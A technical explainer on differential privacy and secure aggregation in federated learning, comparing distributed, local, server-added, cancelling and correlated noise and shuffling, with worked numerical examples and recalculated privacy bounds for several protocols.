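The sum of several discrete Gaussians is not quite a discrete Gaussian, but Kairouz and colleagues proved how small the gap is. For two draws with a variance of 3 each, the probability of every possible total matches that of a single discrete Gaussian to within a factor of about 1 + 10⁻¹². For 1,000 phones that each add noise with a standard deviation of 13.3, the deviation is below 10⁻⁷⁵⁰. Earlier proposals either ignored the gap or avoided it by having all clients generate the same noise from a shared secret seed, which lets any single client compute the noise and subtract it from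 the result.

cpSGD, an earlier system, used binomial noise, which comes from counting heads in a fixed number of coin flips. Binomial noise has a largest possible value. A few extreme totals are therefore possible if a phone holds 38 and impossible if it holds 37, and an observer who sees one of them can rule out 37 with certainty. Such events are rare enough to fit into δ, but they rule out concentrated differential privacy and the tight accounting over many rounds that comes with it.

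### From a model update to a masked vector

Unlike a crash count, a model update is not made up of whole numbers and has no known cap. In the distributed discrete Gaussian mechanism, each client prepares its update in six steps.

1. **Clip.** If the update's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a limit c, the client shrinks the whole vector to length c. This sets the sensitivity.
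2. **Rotate.** The client flips the signs of the entries according to a public random list and multiplies the vector by a Walsh–Hadamard matrix, which spreads the content of each entry evenly over all of them. For example, (8, 0, 0, 0) becomes (4, 4, 4, 4), which still has length 8.
3. **Scale.** It divides every entry by a step size γ, so that a difference of 1 stands for a difference of γ in the original.
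4. **Round.** It rounds each entry up or down at random, so that the average is right. An entry of 42.3 becomes 43 with probability 0.3 and 42 with probability 0.7. If the rounded vector comes out too long, the client rounds again.
5. **Add noise.** It adds an independent discrete Gaussian draw to each entry.
6. **Reduce.** It takes each entry modulo m and passes the result to the secure aggregation protocol.

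The server then undoes the scaling and the rotation.

Rotation keeps the sums inside the range that m allows. Kairouz and colleagues choose γ so that this range covers a set number of standard deviations of the noisy sum. For example, suppose the 1.66-million-parameter model is trained with 1,000 clients, a length limit of 1, a total noise of 0.5 in each entry and 16 bits per entry, which makes m = 65,536. If all updates point the same way, each rotated entry of the sum has a standard deviation of about 0.85. Covering four standard deviations on each side gives γ = 8 × 0.85/65,536 ≈ 0.0001 and a range of ±3.4. Without rotation, four clients whose updates put all their length into the same entry would be enough to make it wrap around.

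| Step | Error it adds to the sum |
|---|---|
| Clip | Shrinks long updates, which biases the sum by an amount that depends on the data |
| Rotate | None, but the vector's length must be a power of two, so it grows from 1,663,370 to 2,097,152 entries |
| Scale | None by itself |
| Round | A random error of about 0.0016 per entry, and slightly longer vectors, which need 0.3% more noise |
| Add noise | A random error of 0.50 per entry |
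| Reduce | If all updates point the same way, about 6 in 100,000 entries wrap around and are off by 6.8; if they point in unrelated directions, almost none do |

The noise error is about 300 times the rounding error. A smaller γ would reduce the rounding error, but it would also narrow the range and make more entries wrap around. Rounding matters more with fewer bits, and at 12 bits the lengthening it causes would roughly double the noise needed.

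Clipping involves a similar compromise, since a lower limit distorts more updates and a higher one raises the sensitivity and therefore the noise. Kairouz and colleagues prove that, for large enough m, the total squared error matches the central model's up to a constant factor. Their proof assumes the updates are already within the limit, so it doesn't account for distortion from clipping.

### Skellam noise

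The Skellam mechanism uses noise that keeps exactly the same type of distribution when summed. A Skellam variable is the difference between two independent Poisson variables, which count events that occur independently at a fixed average rate. Here both Poisson variables have mean λ, so the Skellam variable has variance 2λ. The sum of independent Poisson variables is also Poisson, so the sum of n independent Skellam draws is a Skellam variable whose two Poisson parts each have mean nλ.

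Each phone's noise has a variance of 13.3², or about 178, so λ is 89. A phone might draw 94 and 81 and use the difference, 13, as its noise. If 900 phones remain, the noise in the sum is exactly Skellam with a variance of 160,000, and the guarantee follows from that variance alone.

The discrete Gaussian needs an extra term for the gap described above. In the bound that Kairouz and colleagues prove, this term grows with the square root of the number of entries and falls very quickly as each client's noise grows relative to the rounding step. With 1,000 clients and the 2.1-million-entry vector, noise of one step per client adds about 0.8 to the ratio Δ/σ, which is far too much when the target is 0.237. Noise of two steps per client adds less than 10⁻¹². The extra term matters only when many clients share a small amount of noise and the steps are coarse.

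Very large values are somewhat more likely under Skellam noise than under Gaussian noise, but this difference shrinks as the total variance grows. For the phones, it changes ε by less than 0.0001.

Software can also affect the choice between discrete Gaussian and Skellam noise. The discrete Gaussian sampler that Kairouz and colleagues used accepted only whole-number noise sizes, so they rounded up. Rounding 13.3 up to 14 would raise the phones' total noise from 422 to 443. Poisson samplers accept any mean, so Skellam noise can match the target exactly.

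### Full noise from every client

In *DDP-SA* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026), each client instead adds enough noise to protect its message on its own. In each round, a client computes a gradient for every training example and clips it so that the absolute values of its entries add up to at most Δ. It sums the clipped gradients and adds Laplace noise of scale Δ/ε to every entry. Laplace noise follows a two-sided exponential curve, has a standard deviation of √2 times its scale, and gives differential privacy with δ = 0. The client then divides by its number of examples and shares the result among several intermediate servers. A separate parameter server combines their totals.

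For a phone's crash count, Δ is 100, so ε = 1 requires Laplace noise of scale 100 and standard deviation 141. The server can't remove any of it, so the 1,000 noises add up to

141 × √1,000 = 4,472,

or 11% of a sum of 40,000. Distributed Gaussian noise gives an error of 422, about a tenth as much. The comparison is even less favourable if clients split Laplace noise instead, which is possible because a Laplace variable is the sum of any number of smaller independent parts. The total would then be 141, less than a thirtieth of 4,472.

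When each of n clients adds full local noise, the total noise is √n times as large as when they split one client's noise among them. A million phones each adding full local Laplace noise would reach an error of 0.35%, the same error 1,000 phones reach by splitting the noise.

The extra noise protects clients even if the aggregation fails. If all the intermediate servers pool their shares, they recover only a count with noise of 141, and ε = 1 still holds. In the distributed model, they would recover a count with noise of 13.3, for which ε is 63 at δ = 10⁻⁶. If the intermediate servers don't collude, the protection is stronger than ε = 1, because the parameter server sees only a total with noise of 4,472, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.08.

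Wei and colleagues report that DDP-SA is more accurate than local noise without secret sharing. At ε = 0.1 per round, its R² (where 1 is a perfect fit) was 0.967, compared with 0.936 for local noise alone. But both methods add the same noise, and the shares add up to the same noisy sum, apart from rounding to ten decimal places. Secret sharing therefore can't explain the difference, which more likely comes from chance or implementation details.

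The experiment was also very small: a three-parameter model learned the formula y = x₁ + x₂ + 1 from data held by two to six clients. With so few clients, the total noise under full local noise has a standard deviation at most √6, or about 2.4, times that under distributed noise.

The privacy loss accumulates over rounds. By the formula that Wei and colleagues use, with δ = 10⁻⁴, ε = 0.1 per round adds up to about 24 after 1,000 rounds and about 28 after the 1,218 rounds their training took. At ε = 0.6 per round, R² rose to almost 0.9999, but the total ε after 1,000 rounds is about 575, which is too large to be a useful limit on privacy loss. These values cover only one training example, because the clients clip each example's gradient separately. A client with 1,000 examples has much weaker protection for its data as a whole.

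### Noise from the servers

*FLiPD* (Chandran, Önen and Schneider, 2026) describes a protocol in which two servers, rather than the clients, add noise while the total is still split into shares.

1. Each client splits its update into a short random seed for one server and a full-length share for the other.
2. The servers jointly compare the updates without seeing them and leave out those that differ most from the rest, as a defence against clients that try to damage the model.
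3. They add up the remaining shares.
4. Each server draws its own Laplace noise of scale 2Δ/ε, splits it into two shares and sends one to the other server. Both servers add the shares of both noises to their shares of the total.
5. The servers send their shares of the noisy total to the clients, which combine them.

The noise is drawn outside the joint computation and only added inside it. An earlier system, FLAME, also draws the noise inside, an approach Chandran and colleagues rejected as too inefficient.

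Only the servers add noise, so client dropouts can't reduce it, and the servers don't need to add extra to allow for colluding clients. Even if one server colludes with all but one of the clients, the other server's noise protects the remaining client.

For the crash counts with ε = 1, each server would draw Laplace noise of scale 200, with a standard deviation of 283. The total noise would have a standard deviation of 283 × √2 ≈ 400, or 1% of the sum. A curious server that learns the result from a client can subtract its own noise, but the other server's noise remains. With a sensitivity of 100, that noise alone gives ε = 100/200 = 0.5.

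The protection is therefore twice as strong as stated. Chandran and colleagues assign each server's noise an ε of 0.5 and add the two values, which is correct when each server publishes its own noisy total. Here the servers release a single total containing both noises, and the second noise can only strengthen the first one's guarantee. Each server could halve its noise, for a total of 200, and the result would still satisfy ε = 1 against either server.

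The sensitivity is a more serious problem. FLiPD sets Δ to four times the standard deviation of the distances between the current round's updates, rather than using a fixed limit such as the cap of 100. Differential privacy requires a limit that holds for every possible set of inputs, so a value measured on the actual inputs isn't enough. One client's update can also change which other updates the filter removes, and so shift the total by more than its own contribution. Supporting the stated ε would require a fixed limit on each update and an analysis of the filter.

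The noise adds little communication. With 100 clients and 100,000 parameters, the two servers exchange 7.0 gigabytes per round, 6.8 of them for the filter. Each client uploads 0.4 megabytes, about the same as without protection.

Without attacks, accuracy was 86.7% at recognising human activities from sensor data, compared with 93.3% for plain federated averaging. On handwritten digits it was 90.9%, compared with 92.0%. Chandran and colleagues don't state the ε used in these tests, and the filter may account for part of the loss, so the results don't show how much accuracy is lost at a given level of privacy.

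### Which party each ε covers

The three placements give very different guarantees depending on the observer. The table compares them for the crash counts, with each system's parameters set for a nominal ε of 1.

| Who adds the noise | Noise in the sum | ε against one curious server | ε against someone who recovers a client's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each client adds 1/1,000 of the Gaussian variance | 422 | 1 | 63 |
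| Each client adds full Laplace noise, as in DDP-SA | 4,472 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Two servers add Laplace noise, as in FLiPD | 400 | 0.5 | no limit |

The values 1, 63 and 0.08 in the first two rows are for δ = 10⁻⁶, except the 1 for DDP-SA, which is for δ = 0. The 0.5 for FLiPD is also for δ = 0. The last column describes what happens if the masks fail or the parties holding the shares pool them. In FLiPD, a client's message is then its exact count.

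Each training round usually involves only a random sample of clients. An observer who doesn't know whether a given client took part learns less from the round's result, which lowers ε. Kairouz and colleagues rely on this effect for the ε values they report for training. They note that it holds for analysts who receive the finished model, but not for the server, which knows who took part because it contacts the clients.

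The privacy guarantee in their experiments covers all of one person's data, which is stricter than covering a single training example, as DDP-SA does. On a handwriting task with 3,400 writers, they trained a network of about a million parameters for 1,500 rounds, with 100 writers per round. With enough bits per entry, the accuracy matched what central Gaussian noise gave, apart from a slight gap in one setting at ε = 3. They attribute that gap to their privacy accounting for the sampling, which was less precise for discrete noise and so required more noise.

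Their largest experiment was close in scale to production systems. The task was next-word prediction, for which Google uses federated learning in its Gboard keyboard. The data came from 342,477 users of the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, with 1,000 users in each round. The mechanism again performed as well as central Gaussian noise, but the amount of noise greatly affected ε.

| Noise in the sum, relative to the length limit c | Reported ε against analysts |
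|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 10 |
| 0.3 | about 234 |

Kairouz and colleagues also tested a setting that prioritized accuracy, with noise of only 0.07 times c and a target accuracy of about 25.2%. Since ε is already about 234 at 0.3 times c, this setting gives no meaningful privacy guarantee. The test shows only that the discrete mechanism doesn't reduce accuracy further.

The ε against the server is higher than the reported one. With noise of standard deviation 0.5c, one client's update can shift the sum by two standard deviations, so μ = 2 for a client that the server knows took part. At δ = 10⁻⁶, this gives an ε of about 11 from a single round, which is more than the ε of about 10 against analysts for the entire training run. The ε against the server rises with each further round in which the same client takes part, and after four such rounds μ is 4.

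## Noise that hides each share and cancels in the sum

Noise that stays in the sum adds an error, about 1% of the total for the 1,000 phones at ε = 1. A client can instead hide its count with noise that cancels in the total, so the server gets the exact sum. This protects the client only from the party that reads its message. The exact sum still gives no differential privacy against the server.

### Signal to one party, noise to another

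The split arrangement works in four steps.

1. Client t has a count s_t. It draws a noise value η_t and computes f_t = α·s_t + η_t, where α is a public constant.
2. It sends f_t to the aggregator and η_t to the noise aggregator.
3. The aggregator adds up the messages to get F, and the noise aggregator adds up the noise values to get H. Each sends its total to the server.
4. The server computes (F − H)/α. Since F = αS + H, the result is exactly the sum S.

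With α = 1, three phones might send the following.

| | Count | Noise | Message to the aggregator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone 1 | 37 | 210 | 247 |
| Phone 2 | 82 | −350 | −268 |
| Phone 3 | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 124 | −45 | 79 |

The server subtracts −45 from 79 and gets 124. Both parties have to add up values from the same phones. If a phone's message arrives but its noise value doesn't, the result is off by that value.

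Vepakomma proves that the server learns only the sum. The server sees F and H, and H doesn't depend on any count because clients draw their noise independently of their data. A simulator that knows only S can draw fresh noise for every client, add it up and compute αS plus that total. Its output has exactly the same distribution as the server's view. The proof works for any noise that is independent of the counts.

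The other parties see more or less than this, depending on who pools records.

| Who pools records | What they hold | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregator alone | Every message f | A noisy version of each count |
| Noise aggregator alone | Every noise value η | Nothing |
| Server alone | F and H | The exact sum |
| Noise aggregator and server | Every η, and F | The exact sum |
| Aggregator and server | Every f, and H | The exact sum and a noisy version of each count |
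| Aggregator and noise aggregator | Every f and η | Every exact count |

If the server publishes the sum, the aggregator learns as much as if it had colluded with the server, because it can compute H as F − αS. Clients that collude with the aggregator do less damage here than in the distributed model of differential privacy. Each client's noise protects only its own message, so other clients can't weaken that protection by revealing their own noise.

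### What the aggregator learns from one message

Suppose η follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A client with count 0 sends a value from that curve, and a client with count 100 sends a value from the same curve shifted by 100α. Dividing both by σ gives two curves with standard deviation 1 whose means lie 100α/σ apart. This distance is the μ of Gaussian differential privacy:

μ = (largest change in α·s) / (standard deviation of η) = αΔ/σ.

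A client's protection depends only on the ratio of α to σ, so halving α helps as much as doubling the noise. With α = 1, the 1,000 phones need noise of size 422 for ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The local model needs the same amount, but here the server subtracts all of it.

Because the noise doesn't affect the result, clients can add as much as they like. Noise of size 4,220 brings ε below 0.1 and makes each message only three or four bits longer.

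As with noise in the sum, repeated reports weaken the protection. Ten monthly reports raise μ from 0.237 to 0.749, and reporting on 100 apps at once raises it to 2.37. Larger noise can offset this, but clients have to know in advance how much they will report.

Number formats also limit how much noise can be added to model updates. If clients clip their updates to length 1, two updates can lie up to 2 apart, and ε = 1 requires noise of size 8.4 on each entry. A typical entry of the 1.66-million-parameter model is then about 0.0008, or 11,000 times smaller than the noise. 32-bit floating-point numbers are still precise enough, since rounding a number near 8.4 changes it by at most 0.0000005. With noise 1,000 times larger, rounding could change a message by more than half the size of a typical entry, and the subtraction at the end would no longer give an accurate sum.

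### Matching shuffled noise to clients

PolyVeil, the protocol in Vepakomma's paper, counts the ones in clients' private bit strings. In its earlier design, the server received each client's message f along with the client's name. The clients sent their noise values through a shuffler, a party that strips names and changes the order. The server could add up the noise values and subtract the total, but it seemed unable to match each value to a client.

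The server can match each shuffled noise value to its message because counts are whole numbers. In Vepakomma's example, three clients hold two bits each and α is 0.3. Their messages are 1.20, 1.40 and 0.65, and the shuffled noise values are 0.80, 0.35 and 0.90. The server subtracts each noise value from each message and divides by 0.3, and only the correct pairings give whole numbers.

| Message | Using noise 0.80 | Using noise 0.35 | Using noise 0.90 |
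|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1: 1.20 | 1.33 | 2.83 | **1.00** |
| Client 2: 1.40 | **2.00** | 3.50 | 1.67 |
| Client 3: 0.65 | −0.50 | **1.00** | −0.83 |

Each row has a single whole number, so the clients' counts are 1, 2 and 1. In general, subtracting client j's noise from client t's message gives

s_t + (η_t − η_j)/α.

This is a whole number only if the two noise values differ by an exact multiple of α, which Vepakomma proves has probability zero when the noise is drawn from a continuous range. The server therefore recovers every count, however many clients there are. With 1,000 clients, it needs at most a million subtractions.

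Whole-number noise would prevent this test, but the list of noise values would still help the server. Suppose α = 1 and the 1,000 phones use whole-number noise of size 422. If a phone sends 247, its noise must lie between 147 and 247, because its count lies between 0 and 100. Only about 85 of the 1,000 shuffled noise values fall in that range. The server might narrow the choice further by comparing the phones with each other.

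Vepakomma's corrected design uses a noise aggregator, so that the server receives only the total of the noise.

### PolyVeil's decoys

The scalar version of PolyVeil, in which each client sends one number instead of a whole matrix, follows the split scheme exactly. Vepakomma analyses this version for clients with 100 bits each, so s again lies between 0 and 100. The constant α is 1/400, so the signal α·s lies between 0 and 0.25.

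The noise comes from nine random permutations, called decoys. To make one, the client shuffles the numbers 1 to 200 and counts the odd numbers that land one place above their own, such as 1 in place 2. Each of the 100 odd numbers does so with probability 1/200, so the count averages one half. The client then computes η, a weighted sum of its nine counts with random positive weights that add up to 399/400.

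Vepakomma gives three successively smaller values of ε for the aggregator's view of one client, all at δ = 10⁻⁶.

- **About 13.** This bound limits the ratio of the probabilities of a message under two different counts, over almost all messages, and adds an allowance because the noise isn't exactly Gaussian. The allowance makes up about half of the 13.
- **9.0.** This bound treats the noise as exactly Gaussian and uses concentrated differential privacy. A related measure, Rényi differential privacy, gives the same value.
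- **7.8.** This bound also treats the noise as Gaussian but uses the exact formula for δ(ε), with μ = 1.5.

Part of the improvement therefore comes from dropping the allowance. The theorem behind the allowance also bounds the error in cumulative probabilities, which isn't enough to bound the ratio of two probabilities.

### Checking the values of ε

The recalculations that follow are not in Vepakomma's paper, but they use its definitions and parameters.

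The paper derives a variance of 0.4987 for the count from one decoy, and uses it for the bound of 13. For the other two bounds it uses 1/4. The correct value is 0.4987, because the decoy count behaves almost like a Poisson variable with mean one half, whose variance is also one half. With nine equally weighted decoys, the standard deviation of η is then

(399/400) × √(0.4987/9) = 0.235,

compared with 0.166 for a variance of 1/4. Dividing the largest change in the signal, 0.25, by 0.235 gives μ = 1.06.

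| Bound | Variance used in the paper | ε in the paper | ε with 0.4987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability ratio with allowance | 0.4987 | 13 | 13 |
| Concentrated differential privacy | 1/4 | 9.0 | 6.2 |
| Gaussian differential privacy | 1/4 | 7.8 | 5.2 |

PolyVeil's noise is not Gaussian, and the difference affects ε. If the noise were Gaussian, PolyVeil would be more private than the paper reports.

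For example, the calculation of the spread assumes equal weights, but Vepakomma points out that they would make ε infinite, because the noise could take only a few evenly spaced values. With nine decoys and α = 1/400, the spacing is 0.1108, and no two counts between 0 and 100 could produce the same message, so the aggregator could read every count exactly. PolyVeil therefore requires weights drawn from a continuous range. If every combination of weights is equally likely, the standard deviation rises to about 0.31, and μ would fall to 0.79 under the Gaussian approximation.

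Random weights don't fix the other problem, which is that the noise is never negative. A message f can come only from a count of at most 400·f, so a message of 0.05 rules out every count above 20. A client with no ones sends a value below 0.25 more than a fifth of the time, but a client with 100 ones never does. For this pair of inputs, δ must be more than 0.2, however large ε is.

Some messages reveal the count completely. A decoy gives a count of zero with probability of about e^(−1/2), or 61%. All nine do so with probability of about

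e^(−9/2) = 1.1%.

The noise is then exactly zero, whatever the weights, and the client sends αs. A client with 37 ones sends 0.0925, which the aggregator multiplies by 400 to get 37. Other messages almost never give a whole number when multiplied by 400, so the aggregator knows that 37 is the true count. Among 1,000 clients, this exposes about 11 clients in each run.

The message is exactly 0.0925 with a probability of at least 1.1% if the client has 37 ones, and zero if it has 38. By the definition of differential privacy, δ must then be at least 0.011, so no finite ε holds at δ = 10⁻⁶. A smaller α doesn't change this, because the chance of zero noise depends only on the decoys. With 28 decoys, that chance would fall below one in a million, but averaging more decoys also makes the noise smaller, so α would have to be smaller too.

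Vepakomma notes that any noise with the same variance would give the scalar version the same ε, since the aggregator never sees the permutations. But Gaussian noise would do better, because with a standard deviation of 0.235 it would actually give ε = 5.2, and no client's noise would be exactly zero.

### How well the aggregator can estimate a count

Vepakomma also reports that a message reduces the aggregator's uncertainty about a client's count, measured as variance, by only 0.3%. This result depends on what the aggregator knows beforehand. The paper describes the counts as equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100, but uses a variance of 25, which applies if the 100 bits are independent coin flips. In that case the count is almost always between 40 and 60, so a noisy message can add little to what the aggregator already knows.

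Counts that are equally likely to take any value have a variance of 850. Measured in counts, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.235 × 400 = 94. The share of the variance that a simple linear estimate removes is

V / (V + 94²),

where V is the variance of the counts. This gives 0.3% for V = 25 and about 9% for V = 850. In the second case, the aggregator's typical error falls from 29.2 to 27.8.

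A 9% reduction is still small for a typical client, but it doesn't describe the 11 clients in 1,000 whose counts the aggregator reads exactly.

### Uniform shares give the same sum with no leakage

Clients can replace the bell-curve noise in the two-party split with additive secret sharing modulo 131,072, sending uniformly random shares to the same two parties. This takes the same number of messages, keeps the sum exact, and still fails only if the two parties pool their records.

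Both ε and δ are then zero for the aggregator. Repeated reports don't weaken this protection, because ten uniform numbers reveal no more than one does. Vepakomma also concludes that additive sharing between two servers is better than PolyVeil for a single sum. The paper's case for PolyVeil is based on the matrix version, which can be used to answer further questions after the clients have gone offline.

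Whole-number Gaussian noise with standard deviation 422 fits in about 13 bits if clients cut off values beyond five standard deviations, compared with 17 bits for a uniform share. But encrypting a message adds far more than the four bits saved, and the uniform share doesn't require calculating ε.

Ordinary noise, such as Gaussian noise, is more useful than a uniform mask when some of it might fail to cancel, because the total is still roughly right. A leftover uniform mask makes the total a random number, and the server learns nothing from it until it recovers the mask.

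### Zero-sum noise and unreliable links

Clients can do without a noise aggregator if their noise values add up to zero. Suppose the three phones receive noise values of 210, −350 and 140. They send 247, −268 and 145, which add up to 124. This works like pairwise masking but without modular arithmetic, so clients don't have to convert a model update to whole numbers or choose a modulus. *FedNSA* (Wen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) also uses noise of this kind, with encryption to correlate the clients' noise and secure computation to make it cancel at the server.

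If phone 3 loses its connection, the other two messages add up to −21 instead of 119, because the noise in its missing message of 140 no longer cancels the noise in theirs. *Coding-Enforced Robust Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning Under Unreliable Communication* (Weng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes SecCoGC, a protocol that deals with lost messages by having clients relay each other's.

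Each client's noise, or *key*, is a combination of independent Gaussian draws. Weng and colleagues set conditions for these combinations:

- All keys together add up to zero.
- No combination of fewer keys cancels completely, so a sum over only some of the clients stays hidden.
- All keys have the same variance, so that every client gets equal protection.

The simplest way to make keys is for four clients to draw them independently and the fifth to take minus their total, but this breaks the last condition because the fifth key has much more noise. In one example by Weng and colleagues, its variance was 3 to 16 times that of the others. They instead build five equal keys from five draws Z₁ to Z₅. Client 1 gets −2Z₁ + Z₂ + Z₃, client 2 gets −2Z₂ + Z₃ + Z₄, and so on around the circle. Each draw appears once with −2 and twice with +1, so the keys sum to zero, and each key has a variance of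 4 + 1 + 1 = 6.

Knowing one key reveals a little about the others. The keys of clients 1 and 3 have a covariance of −2, so client 3 can use its own key to reduce its variance for client 1's key from 6 to 5.33. Weng and colleagues account for this when they calculate what a client learns from its neighbours' messages.

Once the clients have their keys, a round works as follows.

1. Each client adds its key to its update and sends the result to some neighbouring clients.
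2. Each client combines its own masked update with those of its neighbours, using fixed coefficients, and sends this *partial sum* to the server.
3. The server combines the partial sums that arrive so that every masked update counts exactly once, and the keys cancel.

For three clients with masked values Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃, the partial sums for the example are as follows.

| Sender | Formula | Value |
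|---|---|---|
| Phone 1 | ½Y₁ + Y₂ | −144.5 |
| Phone 2 | Y₂ − Y₃ | −413 |
| Phone 3 | ½Y₁ + Y₃ | 268.5 |

The server can recover the total, 124, from any two partial sums. It can add the values from phones 1 and 3, subtract phone 2's value from twice phone 1's, or add phone 2's value to twice phone 3's. If only one partial sum arrives, the server can't recover the total. The clients then keep training their own models and try again in the next round, so leftover noise never enters the shared model.

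The server learns slightly more than the sum. Even without phone 2's message, it can subtract phone 3's value from phone 1's to get −413, which is the difference between the second and third counts, 77, plus noise of −490. The keys therefore have to be large enough to hide such differences from the server, as well as to hide single updates from neighbours.

Larger keys don't reduce accuracy, since they cancel completely whenever a round succeeds. Weng and colleagues tested SecCoGC with ten clients, whose links to each other worked 90% of the time and whose links to the server worked about 70% of the time. Each client relied on seven neighbours, and the server needed any three complete partial sums. At these rates, a round would succeed about 70% of the time. SecCoGC came close to the accuracy of training over perfect links. Training with independent noise was much less accurate, and it failed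 to converge at the stronger noise setting unless clients also relayed each other's messages. SecCoGC improved test accuracy over the other methods by as much as 20–70%.

The relaying uses a lot of bandwidth. With seven neighbours, a client training the 1.66-million-parameter model would download about 47 megabytes of masked updates per round. SecCoGC also needs a *key management server* that creates all the keys. It knows as much about the noise as a noise aggregator does, so it must not collude with the server or with the clients' neighbours.

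The recovered sum is exact, so differential privacy for it can come only from the randomness of the other clients' updates. Weng and colleagues derive a formula for this privacy, assuming that updates are Gaussian and independent. For 1,000 clients and 1.66 million parameters at δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives an ε of more than 200, which is too large to be a meaningful privacy guarantee.

### Noise that cancels only partly

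Clients can also protect the sum by leaving some noise in it. In LightDP-FL, by Hong and colleagues, each client adds two kinds of Gaussian noise to its update. Each pair of clients shares a noise value, which one adds and the other subtracts, so it hides their separate messages but cancels in the sum. Each client also draws its own noise value, which stays in the sum and protects it.

The clients agree on seeds for the shared noise once, before training begins, and generate new noise from them in every round. They never reveal the seeds. If a client drops out, the noise it shared with the others stays in the sum as an error.

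*Correlated Privacy Mechanisms for Differentially Private Distributed Mean Estimation* (Vithana, Cadambe and colleagues, 2024) shows that local noise and secure aggregation with distributed noise are the two extremes of one family of schemes. Local noise is independent between clients. At the other extreme, the noise on different messages is so strongly correlated that the messages reveal nothing beyond their noisy sum. Earlier protocols with correlated Gaussian noise either ignored dropouts (CAPE and DECOR) or needed several rounds to repair them (GOPA). The paper's protocol, CorDP-DME, chooses the correlations in advance for a given number of dropouts and colluding clients, and needs only one upload.

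One can calculate the leakage directly when all individual noise values have standard deviation σ_u and all shared ones have σ_r. For a server that sees every message from n clients,

μ² = Δ² · [ 1/(n·σ_u²) + (1 − 1/n)/(σ_u² + n·σ_r²) ].

The first term is the leakage through the sum, whose noise has variance n·σ_u². The second is the additional leakage through the separate messages. Without shared noise, the formula reduces to Δ²/σ_u², as in the local model. As the shared noise grows, the second term shrinks until only the first remains, as in the distributed model.

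If p clients drop out, each of the n − p remaining messages contains p shared values that don't cancel. The noise in the sum then has variance

(n − p)·(σ_u² + p·σ_r²).

Larger shared noise therefore makes the sum more accurate when everyone stays and less accurate when someone leaves, as the table shows for the 1,000 phones. In every row, ε against the server is 1 or slightly less at δ = 10⁻⁶.

| Noise | Individual noise | Shared noise per pair | Noise in the sum if all stay | Noise in the sum if 100 drop out |
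|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (local model) | 422 | none | 13,345 | 12,660 |
| Correlated, set for no dropouts | 13.4 | 133 | 424 | 40,000 |
| Correlated, set for 100 dropouts | 45.3 | 13.9 | 1,434 | 4,383 |
| Distributed noise under uniform masks | 14.1 | uniform mask | 445 | 422 |

If all phones stay, the second row is as accurate as central noise, but if 100 drop out, the error exceeds the remaining phones' true sum of about 36,000. In the third row, the error is 3.6% if everyone stays and 12% if 100 phones leave, compared with 35% for local noise after the same dropouts. Hong and colleagues find the same pattern when they optimise the noise. As the expected number of dropouts rises, individual noise should grow and shared noise should shrink.

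Vithana and colleagues prove that, with up to p dropouts out of n clients, the squared error of their protocol is of order p/n times that of local noise. With 100 dropouts among 1,000 clients, that is about a tenth, close to the ratio in the table. Uniform masks give a far more accurate sum after dropouts, but only because the remaining clients help the server remove the leftover masks.

Correlated noise needs no such recovery step, so clients don't have to distribute key shares and the server doesn't have to regenerate masks for clients that have left. Late messages do no harm either, because the guarantee already assumes that the server reads every message separately. In the 2017 protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, clients needed a second mask to protect them if their messages arrived late.

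Collusion weakens the guarantee gradually. If 333 of the 1,000 phones reveal their individual and shared noise to the server, both terms in the formula grow by about half. The remaining phones' ε rises from 1 to about 1.25, as it does with distributed noise. The 2017 protocol's masks, by contrast, fail completely once the server and its colluders hold enough key shares to rebuild them.

This adds computation for clients, because each has to generate a full-length noise vector for every partner. For the 1.66-million-parameter model, that means about 1.7 billion random numbers per round. Vithana and colleagues suggest that clients could share noise with only a few randomly chosen partners, as in SecAgg+, but this would require recalculating the best noise levels.

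## Shuffling messages before the aggregator reads them

In the local model, the aggregator knows which phone sent which noisy message. The shuffle model places a *shuffler* between the phones and the aggregator. The shuffler collects the noisy messages, removes the senders' names and passes the messages on in random order. The aggregator can still add up all 1,000 values, but it no longer knows which value came from which phone.

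Shuffling alone doesn't protect exact counts, because an aggregator that knew all but one of them could cross those off the list and read the last one. Each phone therefore runs a *local randomiser*, a procedure that turns its count into a noisy message. ε₀ bounds the privacy loss from one message when the aggregator knows who sent it, and ε bounds the privacy loss from the whole shuffled list. Researchers call the drop from ε₀ to ε *privacy amplification by shuffling*.

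### Hiding among copies

Suppose the aggregator knows every count but one and wants to tell whether the last phone, the target, holds 0 or 100. *Hiding Among the Clones* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2020) starts its explanation with the other phones. If the randomiser satisfies ε₀ with δ = 0, a phone with a count of 60 sends any given message at least e^(−ε₀) times as often as either a phone with 0 or a phone with 100 would. We can therefore treat the phone with 60 as if, with probability e^(−ε₀), it flips a coin to choose between 0 and 100 and sends what a phone with that count would send. Otherwise, it draws its message from some other distribution. The paper calls the messages sent after a coin flip clones.

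At ε₀ = 1, this probability is 0.37, so the 999 other phones produce about 367 clones, roughly half of each type. The target adds one more message to one of the two groups. The coin flips alone change the size of each group by about ten, so one extra message is hard to notice.

The proof assumes the aggregator knows which messages are clones and the type of each, which is more than it would really know. With C clones, chance shifts the ratio between the two types by about 2/√C. For n clients, C is about n·e^(−ε₀), so the leakage is proportional to √(e^ε₀/n).

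The full theorem covers any local randomisers with privacy ε₀, even if each client's randomiser depends on earlier messages. If ε₀ ≤ ln(n / (16 ln(2/δ))), the shuffled result is (ε, δ)-differentially private with

ε ≤ ln(1 + (e^ε₀ − 1)/(e^ε₀ + 1) · (8√(e^ε₀ · ln(4/δ))/√n + 8e^ε₀/n)).

The fraction in front reflects the noise in the target's own message. For 1,000 phones with ε₀ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the fraction is 0.462 and the bracket after it is 1.648, so ε is at most ln(1.762) = 0.57. With 100,000 phones, ε is at most 0.073.

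The condition sets a minimum amount of noise that each phone must add. At δ = 10⁻⁶, ε₀ can be at most 1.46 for 1,000 phones and 6.07 for 100,000. The table shows the error when phones use Laplace noise and the average count is 40.

| Phones | ε₀ | Noise per phone | Noise in the sum | Relative to the sum | ε after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 141 | 4,472 | 11% | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 97 | 3,063 | 7.7% | 0.83 |
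| 100,000 | 1 | 141 | 44,721 | 1.1% | 0.073 |
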